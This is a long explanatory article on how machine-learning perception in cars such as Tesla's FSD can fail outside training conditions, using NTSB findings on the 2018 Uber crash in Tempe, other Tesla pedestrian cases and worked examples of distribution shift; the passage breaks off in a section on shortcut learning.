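# Robustness of consumer AI products outside their training conditions: Tesla and the pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk

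## How a car learns to recognise a pedestrian

Many consumer products, from cars to doorbell cameras, use machine learning to perceive their surroundings. A computer model fitted to a large collection of examples turns sensor readings into a description of what is nearby. Robustness is the degree to which such a product keeps working when conditions differ from those examples. A common illustration is a car that brakes for people on a crosswalk (a marked place for pedestrians to cross) but fails to recognise someone who crosses elsewhere. Tesla, the American electric car maker, sells the best-known product this could apply to. In the investigated crash that fits this example, a test vehicle belonging to Uber, not Tesla, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

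### The chain from camera to brake

Engineers have traditionally built automated driving as a pipeline of separate programs, each passing its result to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual order. Sensors collect raw data, and a localisation step places the car on a map. The perception system then finds and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction step forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds, a planning step chooses the car's path, and a control step converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

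Suppose a person steps off the kerb in the middle of a block, 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Hard braking from that speed takes about 14 metres on a dry road, so the car has a little under two seconds to recognise the person and start braking.

The software first has to detect that some region of the image contains an object. It usually gives each candidate region a confidence score and discards those below a threshold. If the person scores too low in frame after frame, they are "not detected", so the later steps receive nothing and the car carries on as if the road were empty. Lowering the threshold doesn't simply fix this, because shadows and reflections then pass it too and the car brakes for nothing. Cars already brake hard without visible reason, a fault known as phantom braking. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Mary Cummings, a former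 senior safety adviser at the US road safety regulator NHTSA, reports that the agency wrote to Tesla in May 2022 about 758 such complaints. She considers the cause unexplained, so the complaints aren't necessarily due to low thresholds.

Classification assigns the object to a category such as pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle. A person whom the software labels as something else is "detected but misclassified". The car may still brake, since a misclassified object remains an obstacle. The error causes problems later, when the software uses the category to predict how the object will move. It would probably expect a person labelled as a cyclist to travel along a lane, and one labelled as a parked vehicle to stay still.

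A single image doesn't show how fast an object is moving, so the software tracks the object by matching its position from one frame to the next and calculating its speed and direction from those positions. If the matching fails, or if the software discards the earlier positions, a walking person can look like a new object that is standing still. Tracking errors therefore tend to show up in the next step, when the software forecasts the person's path.

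"Path wrongly predicted" refers to an error in that forecast. A person 1.5 metres from the car's lane who walks at normal speed will be in it after about a second, but a model that predicts people at an unmarked kerb will wait will forecast a clear lane. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Uber's system in Tempe detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but misclassified her and never correctly predicted her path. Systems can also mispredict the paths of vehicles. Cummings recounts that in June 2022 a Cruise robotaxi stopped halfway through a left turn because its software had wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn, and the oncoming car hit it.

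Finally, the car can fail to give way even when every earlier step is right. In this failure, "seen but not yielded to", the planning software may leave too small a margin or start to brake too late. Tesla's owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that the system "may not always detect or appropriately react to pedestrians". The four failures look the same to a bystander because the car does not slow down in any of them, so telling them apart requires a record of what each step produced.

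Most new cars also have automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when it predicts a collision. This is a backup, but not a fully independent one, because it must also detect the person, and in a car with only cameras it also relies on camera images.

### Labelled examples and held-out tests

The model in a car learns to recognise pedestrians from labelled images, called training data, rather than from a programmer's description. People go through the images, draw a box around each person and attach the label "pedestrian". Tesla has employed hundreds of people to label short clips from its cars' cameras in this way. During training, the model produces an output for an image, a formula measures how far that output is from the label, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. The program repeats this many times over the whole collection.

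Safety engineers normally check software against a written specification. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) points out that a formal specification is generally not feasible for machine-learning models, because they learn their categories from the training data. The training examples take the place of the specification, and what the model learns can differ from what its designers wanted. If nearly every person in the training images stood on white stripes, the model could learn the stripes as part of the pattern it associates with "pedestrian", and engineers could not detect this by reading the code.

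A model can also do well on its training data by memorising it. Developers therefore set some labelled examples aside, keep them out of training, and score the model on those. Let *h* be the model, *x* an image, *y* its correct label and *D* the distribution, meaning the mix of situations from which the examples come. The quantity of interest is the true error:

R(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], for pairs (x, y) drawn from D

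Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody knows *D* in full. Developers estimate it by counting mistakes on *m* held-out examples:

R̂(h) = (number of held-out examples where h(x) ≠ y) / m

The estimate is sound if the training and held-out examples are independent draws from the same distribution. It applies to the road only if conditions there also resemble that distribution. The score cannot test whether they do, because the held-out images come from the same source as the training images. When the mix of situations in use differs from the mix in training, researchers call this distribution shift.

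The score is also an average, so it can be high even when the model fails on most images of a rare group. In an invented example, a test set has 10,000 held-out images of pedestrians, of which 100 show someone crossing away from a crosswalk. A model that misses 80 of those 100 and only 99 of the other 9,900 makes 179 mistakes, so it scores just over 98%. In a town where half of all pedestrians cross away from crosswalks, the same model would miss about 40% of pedestrians.

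### Driver assistance and test vehicles

The engineering society SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, which is driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver must supervise at all times. At Level 4, the system drives without a human driver, but only on the roads, at the speeds, and in the weather and light its maker designed it for. TechSpot puts Tesla's consumer product at Level 2 and Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers within mapped areas, at Level 4.

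Uber's vehicle in Tempe was a test vehicle, not a consumer product or a finished robotaxi. According to the NTSB, it was a modified Volvo with lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), radar and cameras, and its developmental system worked only on designated routes that Uber had mapped beforehand. On those routes, the system performed all driving tasks while an operator sat inside to monitor it and take over in an emergency.

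A Tesla owner is a private customer who can use the company's software on most roads. Tesla's and Uber's arrangements share a weakness in that both rely on a person to watch a machine that usually needs no help. An explanation of a crash in either case has to cover both why the software failed and why the person didn't step in. But findings about Uber's software can't be assumed to apply to Tesla's, because the sensors, programs and intended use were different.

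### Tesla's product in late 2026

Tesla began leaving radar out of its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic distance sensors in 2022, and its driving software now works from cameras. A single camera image doesn't measure distance directly, so the model has to infer it from the pictures. Lidar and radar can return an echo from a person whether or not any model recognises her, so they mainly guard against a pedestrian not being detected. They help less with errors made after detection, as in the case of Uber's vehicle, which had both.

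Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance product despite its name. According to Tesla's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, it follows the road to a chosen destination, negotiates intersections and roundabouts, changes lanes, and reacts to pedestrians and other road users. Drivers can use it on most roadways, including city streets, but they remain responsible throughout. A cabin camera monitors whether the driver is watching the road, and the system issues escalating warnings if not. After several ignored warnings it switches off for the rest of the trip, and after five such shutoffs its use is suspended for a week.

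Autopilot, the name many people know Tesla's automation by, was a simpler package than FSD, combining cruise control that follows the traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla discontinued it in the United States and Canada in January 2026, according to the Reuters report *Tesla Pivots to Full-Service Driving in US, Canada* (Newsmax, 2026). New cars there come with only the cruise control, and customers who want the software to steer must subscribe to FSD, which was $99 a month when the change took effect. Regulators had objected to the names. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports the state's finding that "Autopilot" misled buyers and says the cars cannot operate as autonomous vehicles. In Europe, Tesla renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" after German objections, as Lambert reported in October in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving'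 name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026). Cars built before 2026 may still have Autopilot, and older crash reports often concern it rather than FSD.

Tesla's cars run different versions of FSD on different computers, so a test of one combination does not establish how another will respond to a pedestrian. Tesla began releasing version 15 to a first group of American customers on 21 November 2026, while cars with the older Hardware 3 computer run a reduced form of version 14, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). Tesla had 1.7 million paying FSD customers by December, according to a figure that its chief executive, Elon Musk, gave shareholders, reported in Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026).

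### End-to-end systems and the search for a cause

Tesla's FSD stopped using a modular pipeline with version 12, released in 2024. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that a single neural network replaced the whole sequence from camera input to vehicle control, along with thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Engineers call this an end-to-end system.

In the first training stage that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe for such systems, the model learns to reproduce how human drivers steered and controlled their speed, given what the cameras recorded. The driver's action replaces the label, so the model can learn to slow down for people without having a category called "pedestrian". In a second stage, developers use recorded and simulated edge cases (situations the designers did not provide for) and reward the model for safe outcomes. Developers add this stage because imitation is weak where examples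 are sparse. If the recorded drivers seldom met anyone in the middle of a block, the model has little to copy.

There are good reasons to build cars this way. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that a conventional detector usually outputs only a box and a class label, and so drops context that could improve the car's decision. One example is the direction of a person's gaze. Nebot and Berrio Perez go further and credit large end-to-end models with responding appropriately to unusual pedestrian behaviour without being programmed to do so. They are plainly enthusiastic about the approach, and their statement describes what such models can do without saying how often they fail.

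The cause of an error is harder to find in an end-to-end system than in a modular one. In a modular system, an investigator can check the output of each step to find the module that malfunctioned, an advantage that *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) puts first. A purely end-to-end model may have no such outputs. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this loss of interpretability among the design's significant drawbacks because it complicates debugging, verification and any guarantee of safety. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) explains that some models map images straight to driving actions, while others also learn object detection as a side task, partly so that engineers can inspect the result. Other techniques highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output. Mohseni and colleagues cite one that traced a steering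 network's output to lanes, road edges and parked vehicles, but they caution that nobody has proved such explanations complete.

Earlier versions of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software drew the detected cars and people on the screen as computer graphics. The latest release, version 15, replaces the "explicit model signals" with a realistic video that the driving network itself generates, according to the release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). The presence or absence of a person in that video would not prove whether the person affected the braking. Tesla had already warned in its manual that the display may not include everything FSD takes into account. If such a car failed to slow for someone in the middle of a block, the camera footage and the brake record would establish that it failed. Determining which of the four kinds of failure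 occurred would probably require access to the model, to run it again on footage altered to move the person or add a crosswalk.

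## The pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk: what the crash records show

### Which crash the example describes

No known official investigation has found that a Tesla failed to detect a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The investigated crash that fits this description involved an Uber vehicle, which killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, on North Mill Avenue in Tempe on 18 March 2018. The press correctly named Uber at the time. Fortune (2019) reported the finding about "jaywalking", or crossing a road where the law doesn't allow it, as a finding about Uber's software. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* covers crashes of developmental systems, including the Tempe crash, and links elsewhere for partial automation, the class that includes Tesla's driver assistance.

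The closest Tesla case is probably a crash in Mission Viejo, California, on 17 May 2022. A Model 3 with Autopilot engaged struck and killed a pedestrian on Interstate 5, a freeway. Public accounts don't establish whether the car detected the pedestrian, or whether the pedestrian was crossing the freeway or walking along it.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that Teslas handle pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk well. The NTSB was opening only about 25 to 30 highway investigations a year when it began investigating its first fatal Tesla crash in 2016. Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA have mostly confirmed that the automation was on, not whether the software detected the pedestrian or how it classified them. Crash records also leave out cases where the driver braked in time to avoid a collision.

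### Mill Avenue and Uber's test route

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* covers how Uber's software worked and what it recorded, and the agency's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the findings and probable cause. Both describe the software and rely on logs that Uber supplied. Investigators found the speeds in those logs consistent with data from the Volvo's factory-fitted recorders, but they had no second source for the software's labels and predicted paths.

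At 9:58 p.m. the vehicle was on its second lap of an 18-kilometre test loop. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the speed limit was 45 mph (72 km/h). Herzberg was crossing from the wide median between the two carriageways. The nearest crosswalk was about 116 metres to the north, and the next one to the south was more than 800 metres away. A brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath, although the city had put up four signs prohibiting pedestrians from crossing. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks.

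All of this was within the operating conditions Uber had set for its tests. The company allowed speeds up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads, day and night, in any weather except heavy rain and snow. Its vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times.

Uber knew that people crossed in the middle of a block, but the designers of its software had not provided for it. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians while the software was driving, and Uber trained its operators for these encounters on a closed course with motorised dummies. In June 2018 the city counted 66 pedestrians in 24 hours along about 150 metres of the road, though a nearby concert probably raised the number.

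### The changing labels

The table below covers the log from the first radar contact to when the software registered an emergency. The distances are approximate because they assume a constant 43.5 mph (19.4 metres per second), while the vehicle's actual speed was slightly higher at first and slightly lower at the end. The distance at first contact, 109 metres, is close to the NTSB's figure of 350 feet (107 metres).

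| Seconds before impact | Distance to impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 109 m | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 101 m | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 82 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 76 m | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 74 to 53 m | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
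| 2.6 | 51 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 49 m | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 29 m | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 23 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software labeled an object "other" when it could not identify it. The label "pedestrian" never appears. Some accounts of the crash give different figures because they rely on the NTSB's preliminary report of May 2018, which put the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the emergency at 1.3 seconds.

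The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal, which was the kind of movement the designers considered typical for the object's label. It usually assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, and it could assign a bicycle in a lane the same goal. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

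Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions and, in most cases, predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the label was the same at the next reading, the software could use the object's movement again, but it also applied the goal for that label. The forecasts in the log therefore alternate between an object standing still and an object travelling along the neighbouring lane, neither of which would bring her in front of the car.

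A person walking at an ordinary pace of 1.4 metres per second covers about 4 metres between 5.6 and 2.6 seconds before impact. If the program had kept the object's earlier positions each time it changed the label, instead of discarding them, it would have had a record of steady movement across the road towards the car's lane, whatever the label.

At 1.5 seconds the software still predicted that she would not move, but it now placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her to the right. She kept walking in that direction, and by 1.2 seconds the plan no longer worked.

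### "Did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians"

The NTSB's best-known finding about the crash is that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report repeats this finding almost word for word.

The sentence covers two faults, and the documents explain the one in path prediction much better than the other. The software assigned a goal to pedestrians near a crosswalk but no explicit goal to pedestrians elsewhere. It could still predict that someone would cross mid-block by extending their observed movement, but only if it had continuously labelled them a pedestrian. To predict Herzberg's path this way, it would have needed to label her correctly and keep that label from one reading to the next.

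Why the software never labeled her a pedestrian is less clear. The NTSB attributes this to the missing crosswalk as well, but neither document describes a step in which the software checked for a crosswalk before it chose a label. The software also had rules for pedestrians away from crosswalks, which would have had no purpose if it could never apply the "pedestrian" label there. The bicycle at her side may have contributed, since "bicycle" was one of the labels she did receive. The log does not show whether missing training data was the cause.

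The *Vehicle Automation Report* is inconsistent about the first label. Its text gives "other", but its table gives "vehicle", from radar, followed by "other" 0.4 seconds later. The final report gives "vehicle". The discrepancy makes little difference to the explanation, because neither label led to a forecast that she would cross.

It is therefore accurate to say that Uber's software failed to recognise a pedestrian, and inaccurate to say that it failed to detect her.

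In the video from the vehicle's cameras, the pedestrian becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, when the car was some 39 metres away. But NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than in the dash camera's recording, and cameras differ in how well they work in low light. The video therefore doesn't show that a car with only cameras, such as a Tesla, would not have detected her sooner.

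### Why the car did not brake

The distance that a car needs to stop is its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, so the distance was:

d = v² / 2a = 19.4² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

The radar first detected the pedestrian when the car was 109 metres away, four times the distance it needed to stop. By the time the software identified the emergency, the car was 23 metres away and could no longer stop in time.

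Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed, which made the margin smaller than this formula suggests. At that rate, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum, and the car travels about 25 metres in that time. The full stopping distance is roughly 40 metres, so the software had to start braking by about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop the car within its own limits. At that point, it classified her as a bicycle and predicted a path along the next lane. The sensors had already detected her, but the software did not work out where she was going until about a second later.

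The software then waited one more second. Uber called this "action suppression". When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms would otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. The delay guarded against phantom braking but also made the car respond late to a real person. At 19.4 metres per second, the car covered 19 of the remaining 23 metres during that second.

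After the delay, the software was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed if that would still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard to make an unavoidable impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The whole arrangement depended on the operator, who had received no signal when the emergency began.

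Removing the delay alone would not have been enough. If the brakes had started to act at 1.2 seconds but built up no faster than Uber allowed, the car would still have reached her at about 34 mph, by the same arithmetic, instead of the actual 39 mph (63 km/h). Tempe police calculated that the Volvo could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in about 21 metres. With full braking, it would probably still have reached her position, because brakes take a fraction of a second to respond, but at a far lower speed.

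### The Volvo's own brakes

The car came with Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could respond to pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and crossing angle. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Braking began 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. Slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, so it didn't need to stop before reaching her path.

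These results probably overstate the system's performance. Volvo ran the simulation on its own product and assumed ideal sensors, which in effect meant assuming that the car would recognise a woman pushing a bicycle at night, as Uber's software had failed to do. The car was also travelling close to 43 mph, the highest speed at which the pedestrian function worked. Even so, the simulation supports the NTSB's narrower finding that Uber removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's braking without fully replacing it. A second system that brakes just before a collision does not depend on a correct forecast several seconds ahead.

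### The operator

Uber's main safeguard was the person in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez. She was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake. According to the NTSB, she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in about the last three minutes. Her final glance began 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and lasted about 5 seconds.

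Vasquez told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet operators used to communicate with the software, but the tablet recorded no input from her in the final 19 minutes. Her phone account was also streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

An attentive driver would probably have had time to stop. Investigators found that nothing blocked the view from the driver's seat during the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. In a police test at the same hour, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 194 metres away, although the driver was going 5 mph and knew what to look for. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as that road allowed needs about 50 metres to stop, less than half the distance available. The Tempe police department later concluded that the crash was entirely avoidable, although its chief had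 said the day after the crash that it would have been hard to avoid whether a person or the software was driving.

Vasquez had driven the route 73 times with the software in control, and those uneventful trips help explain her distraction. The NTSB treated it as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had made such complacency more likely. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each vehicle, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more vehicles. Uber recorded each operator on camera but rarely checked the recordings, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's.

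### The probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency contributed to the crash, and the NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

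The NTSB addressed the software's errors in its separate findings, not in that list. It concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its system's known limitations, including its inability to classify a person crossing midblock and predict her path. The agency reasoned that a system under development is expected to fail, so the danger depends on the safeguards around it. This is a sensible way to judge a test programme, but it works less well for a consumer product, because a private owner has not had three weeks of training as a test operator and did not buy the car to find its faults.

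The NTSB doesn't assign fault or legal liability when it determines probable cause, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in claims for damages. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

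### Uber's changes after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018, after changing most of the parts that had failed. The revised software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It no longer suppressed braking, and it would brake hard to reduce an impact it could not prevent. Its braking could also build up four times as fast. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, after engineers had moved Uber's radars to a different frequency. Uber also returned to having two people in each vehicle.

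The company then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software. It told the NTSB that the software classified Herzberg correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This is good evidence that the sensors had gathered enough information, but much weaker evidence that the new software would handle another unusual pedestrian, because the engineers had changed it partly in response to this crash.

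Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It had not tested whether the software could work without the delay at 45 mph.

Nothing in the Tempe documents indicates that Tesla's software discards an object's history or ties a pedestrian's expected movement to crosswalks.

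### Tesla's pedestrian cases

The cases people cite against Tesla involve other kinds of failure. The one that seems closest to the example appears in a video from San Francisco that a Tesla enthusiast posted in May 2023. A car running FSD, which Tesla still called a beta, approached a marked crosswalk with a pedestrian on it. The car's screen displayed the pedestrian, but the car drove through without yielding. Nobody was hurt. The enthusiast praised the software for behaving like a human driver who could tell there was enough room, but California law requires drivers to yield to a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk.

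The software evidently detected this pedestrian, who was on a crosswalk, but did not yield. That is almost the reverse of the example. The video is also weak evidence, because one clip cannot show how often the software behaves this way, and no regulator is known to have made a finding about it. Tesla is not known to have responded to the video, though its manual contains a general warning about pedestrians.

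#### Kanagawa, 2018

On 29 April 2018, six weeks after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X killed a 44-year-old man on an expressway in Kanagawa, Japan. Members of a motorcycle club had stopped in the far right lane to help a friend after an earlier accident, and the man was standing apart from the group to direct traffic around it. The Tesla's driver had engaged Autopilot and fallen asleep. According to a later lawsuit, the vehicle ahead changed lanes to avoid the group, and the Tesla then accelerated from 24 to 38 km/h and drove into a van, motorcycles and people.

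When the vehicle in front moves aside, adaptive cruise control speeds up again unless it detects what that vehicle was blocking from view. The NTSB had documented the same sequence in a January 2018 crash in Culver City, California, that did not involve a pedestrian. A Tesla on Autopilot began accelerating towards its set speed after the vehicle ahead steered around a parked fire truck, and it hit the truck at 31 mph.

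The Kanagawa plaintiffs claimed that Autopilot could not handle a situation that drivers were almost certain to meet, and that it did too little to detect an inattentive driver. No American court ruled on either claim. Tesla said it would accept a case in Japan, and a federal judge in California dismissed the suit in September 2020, ruling that it belonged there. An appeals court agreed. A Japanese court convicted the driver of criminal negligence and gave him a three-year suspended sentence. The conviction did not establish whether the car failed to detect the man or detected him and did not react.

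The same uncertainty surrounds other cases in which Teslas on Autopilot killed people on or beside a road. In May 2020 a truck driver died near Arendal, Norway, while securing a load next to his parked truck. Norway's accident investigators noted that he was standing in the truck's shadow, where the Tesla's driver may have had difficulty seeing him. In July 2021 a man who had stopped to change a tyre died on the Long Island Expressway in New York. The fatal crash in Arizona in November 2023, which involved FSD and low sun, led to a federal investigation into poor visibility. None of these people was crossing the road in the ordinary sense. They were where a driver on a fast road doesn't expect anyone to stand, which is a related but different difficulty.

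#### Key Largo, 2019

The case with the largest legal consequences is further from the example, because the Tesla did not hit the pedestrians directly. In 2019 a driver was heading home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Model S with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light where the road ended at a T-junction, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe spun into two people outside it, killing a young woman and injuring a man.

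The woman's family claimed that the car was defective because it failed to register stationary objects ahead. Where the driver was using Autopilot also mattered. Tesla advised drivers to use it only on limited-access roads, such as freeways, but the software let them switch it on wherever the lane markings were good enough. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash in Florida, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla restrict the system to the conditions it was designed for. Uber's test software, by contrast, would engage only on its mapped routes.

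On 1 August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash. Tesla's share of the damages was as much as $243 million, most of it punitive. The company called the verdict wrong and said it would appeal. It argued that no car of the time would have prevented the crash and that the driver alone was at fault, because he had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The driver had accepted blame from the start and settled separately with the family.

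If a driver is pressing the accelerator, a car's failure to slow down doesn't prove that its cameras missed the obstacle, because the software may be designed to let the driver override it. A jury can hold a company partly responsible for allowing or encouraging such use without deciding whether the software detected the parked car.

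## What distribution shift is and how it makes perception fail

Crash investigators seldom have enough evidence to explain why a model did not recognise someone. Researchers can study such failures by changing the conditions a model works in and counting its errors. Most of this research concerns distribution shift.

### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* be a camera image and *y* the correct answer for it, such as "pedestrian". P_train(x, y) is the probability of that pair of image and answer in the training data, and P_use(x, y) is its probability on the road. Distribution shift means that:

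P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

No collection of training images matches the road exactly, so some difference always exists. That difference does harm when the situations a model handles badly become more common, or when the correct answers change.

The probability of a pair splits into two factors, and there are two ways to split it:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the image, and P(x | y) is the probability of an image given the answer. The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

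In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. A car trained mostly on images from daytime driving gets darker images at night, but the correct label for a dimly lit pedestrian is still "pedestrian." Mohseni and colleagues list weather, lighting and the seasons as causes, and subtler ones such as image compression.

In label shift, the frequencies of the classes change, but the members of each class look the same. When a football match ends, images of the streets around the stadium contain far more pedestrians than the average training image, though each one looks ordinary. A model that has learned that pedestrians are rare will need too much evidence before it reports one.

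In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes. For example, at a red light with a clear road to the right, a driver in most of the United States may turn right after stopping, but a driver in New York City generally has to wait. More training images from elsewhere would not teach a model the New York rule, because the images look the same but the right answer is different. Differences in labelling conventions can cause the same problem. *BMD-45* (2026), a study of vehicle detection in traffic-camera images, left motorcycles out of one comparison because its own labellers had drawn the box around both machine and rider, while the other dataset's labellers had usually boxed only the machine.

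A pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk is mainly a case of covariate shift, because the label stays "pedestrian" while the scene around the person changes. In practice, the kinds of distribution shift occur together. For example, a new city can have different streets, more pedestrians and different traffic rules.

### Unfamiliar inputs, dirty cameras and attacks

Distribution shift is a change from the training data in the overall mix of situations, whereas an out-of-distribution input is a single input of a kind that the training data hardly contained. Either can occur without the other. A town where many people cross in the middle of the block can shift the distribution without producing any unfamiliar kind of image. A person in a horse costume is an out-of-distribution input even in a city that otherwise matches the training data. Researchers differ on which inputs count as out-of-distribution.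 Mohseni and colleagues reserve the term for inputs that share no content with the training data, such as a letter from an alphabet the model never learned, and the person in the costume might not meet that definition.

Sensor failure is a fault in the instrument. Mud on a lens can produce images as unfamiliar as fog does, but the outside world has not changed, and cleaning the lens fixes the problem. Low sun is harder to classify because the camera works as designed but still records very little.

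An attack differs from both because someone chooses the input to make the model fail. Mohseni and colleagues cite printed patches that cause errors when an attacker sticks them on real objects. By contrast, Lohn (2020) writes in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that "the snow will not change the way it falls" to interfere with an algorithm. Tests for natural shift can therefore use fixed conditions, while a defence against attackers has to work even after they have studied it.

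### A change of mix alone

Even a much better model than the one in the earlier 10,000-image example can suffer from a change of mix alone. In this invented case, 98% of the pedestrians in the training data are on crosswalks, and the model misses 0.1% of them. The other 2% are elsewhere on the road, and the model misses 20% of those. The held-out images have the same mix, so the test result is:

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 20% ≈ 0.5%

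In a town where 30% of pedestrians cross away from crosswalks, the share of people missed becomes:

0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 20% ≈ 6.1%

The error rate is twelve times as high, yet the model is the same and so is its error rate within each group.

A developer who had scored the two groups separately could have roughly predicted this without driving in the town. Only 200 of the 10,000 held-out pedestrians would be away from a crosswalk, and 40 misses out of 200 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 14% to 26%, so the forecast for the town would range from about 4% to 8%. The forecast would also assume that the people crossing in the town look like the 200 in the test. If the town's streets are also darker, the 20% miss rate may be wrong.

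### Context as a prior

The surroundings also affect how much evidence a model needs before it reports a person. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after seeing the shape = strength of the evidence × odds beforehand

In another invented example, a pedestrian is 20 times as likely as something else, such as a signpost and its shadow, to produce a certain shape in the image. Half of the candidate shapes on crosswalks in the training data were people, so the odds that a candidate is a person are 1 to 1 before considering its shape and 20 to 1 afterwards, a probability of 95%. In the middle of a block, the training data had one person for every 200 other things, so the same shape gives odds of 20 to 200, or 1 to 10, and a probability of only 9%. Software that discards candidates below 50% would keep a person on the crosswalk but discard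 the same person in the middle of the block.

On roads like those in the training data, dropping the shape is the right decision because ten out of eleven such shapes would be false alarms. The decision becomes wrong on a street where people often cross. If the true odds of a pedestrian there are 1 to 10 before the shape is detected, the correct probability after detecting it is 67%, but the model still produces 9%.

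A second frame from a car's camera adds much less evidence than the first, because consecutive frames are almost the same picture. If the two frames were independent, together they would raise the strength of the evidence to 400 to 1, enough to overcome odds of 1 to 200. The example only approximates how training on a lopsided mix of examples can affect a neural network, which doesn't carry out this multiplication as a separate step.

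### Shortcuts

The model's expectation of few people in the middle of a block would be less of a problem if it were separate from how the model recognizes a person, but training does not enforce that separation. Training favors any pattern that reduces error, and a background that usually appears with an object reduces error just as well as the object's shape does. Researchers call a rule that relies on the background a shortcut, because it gives the right answer only as long as the object and background keep appearing together.

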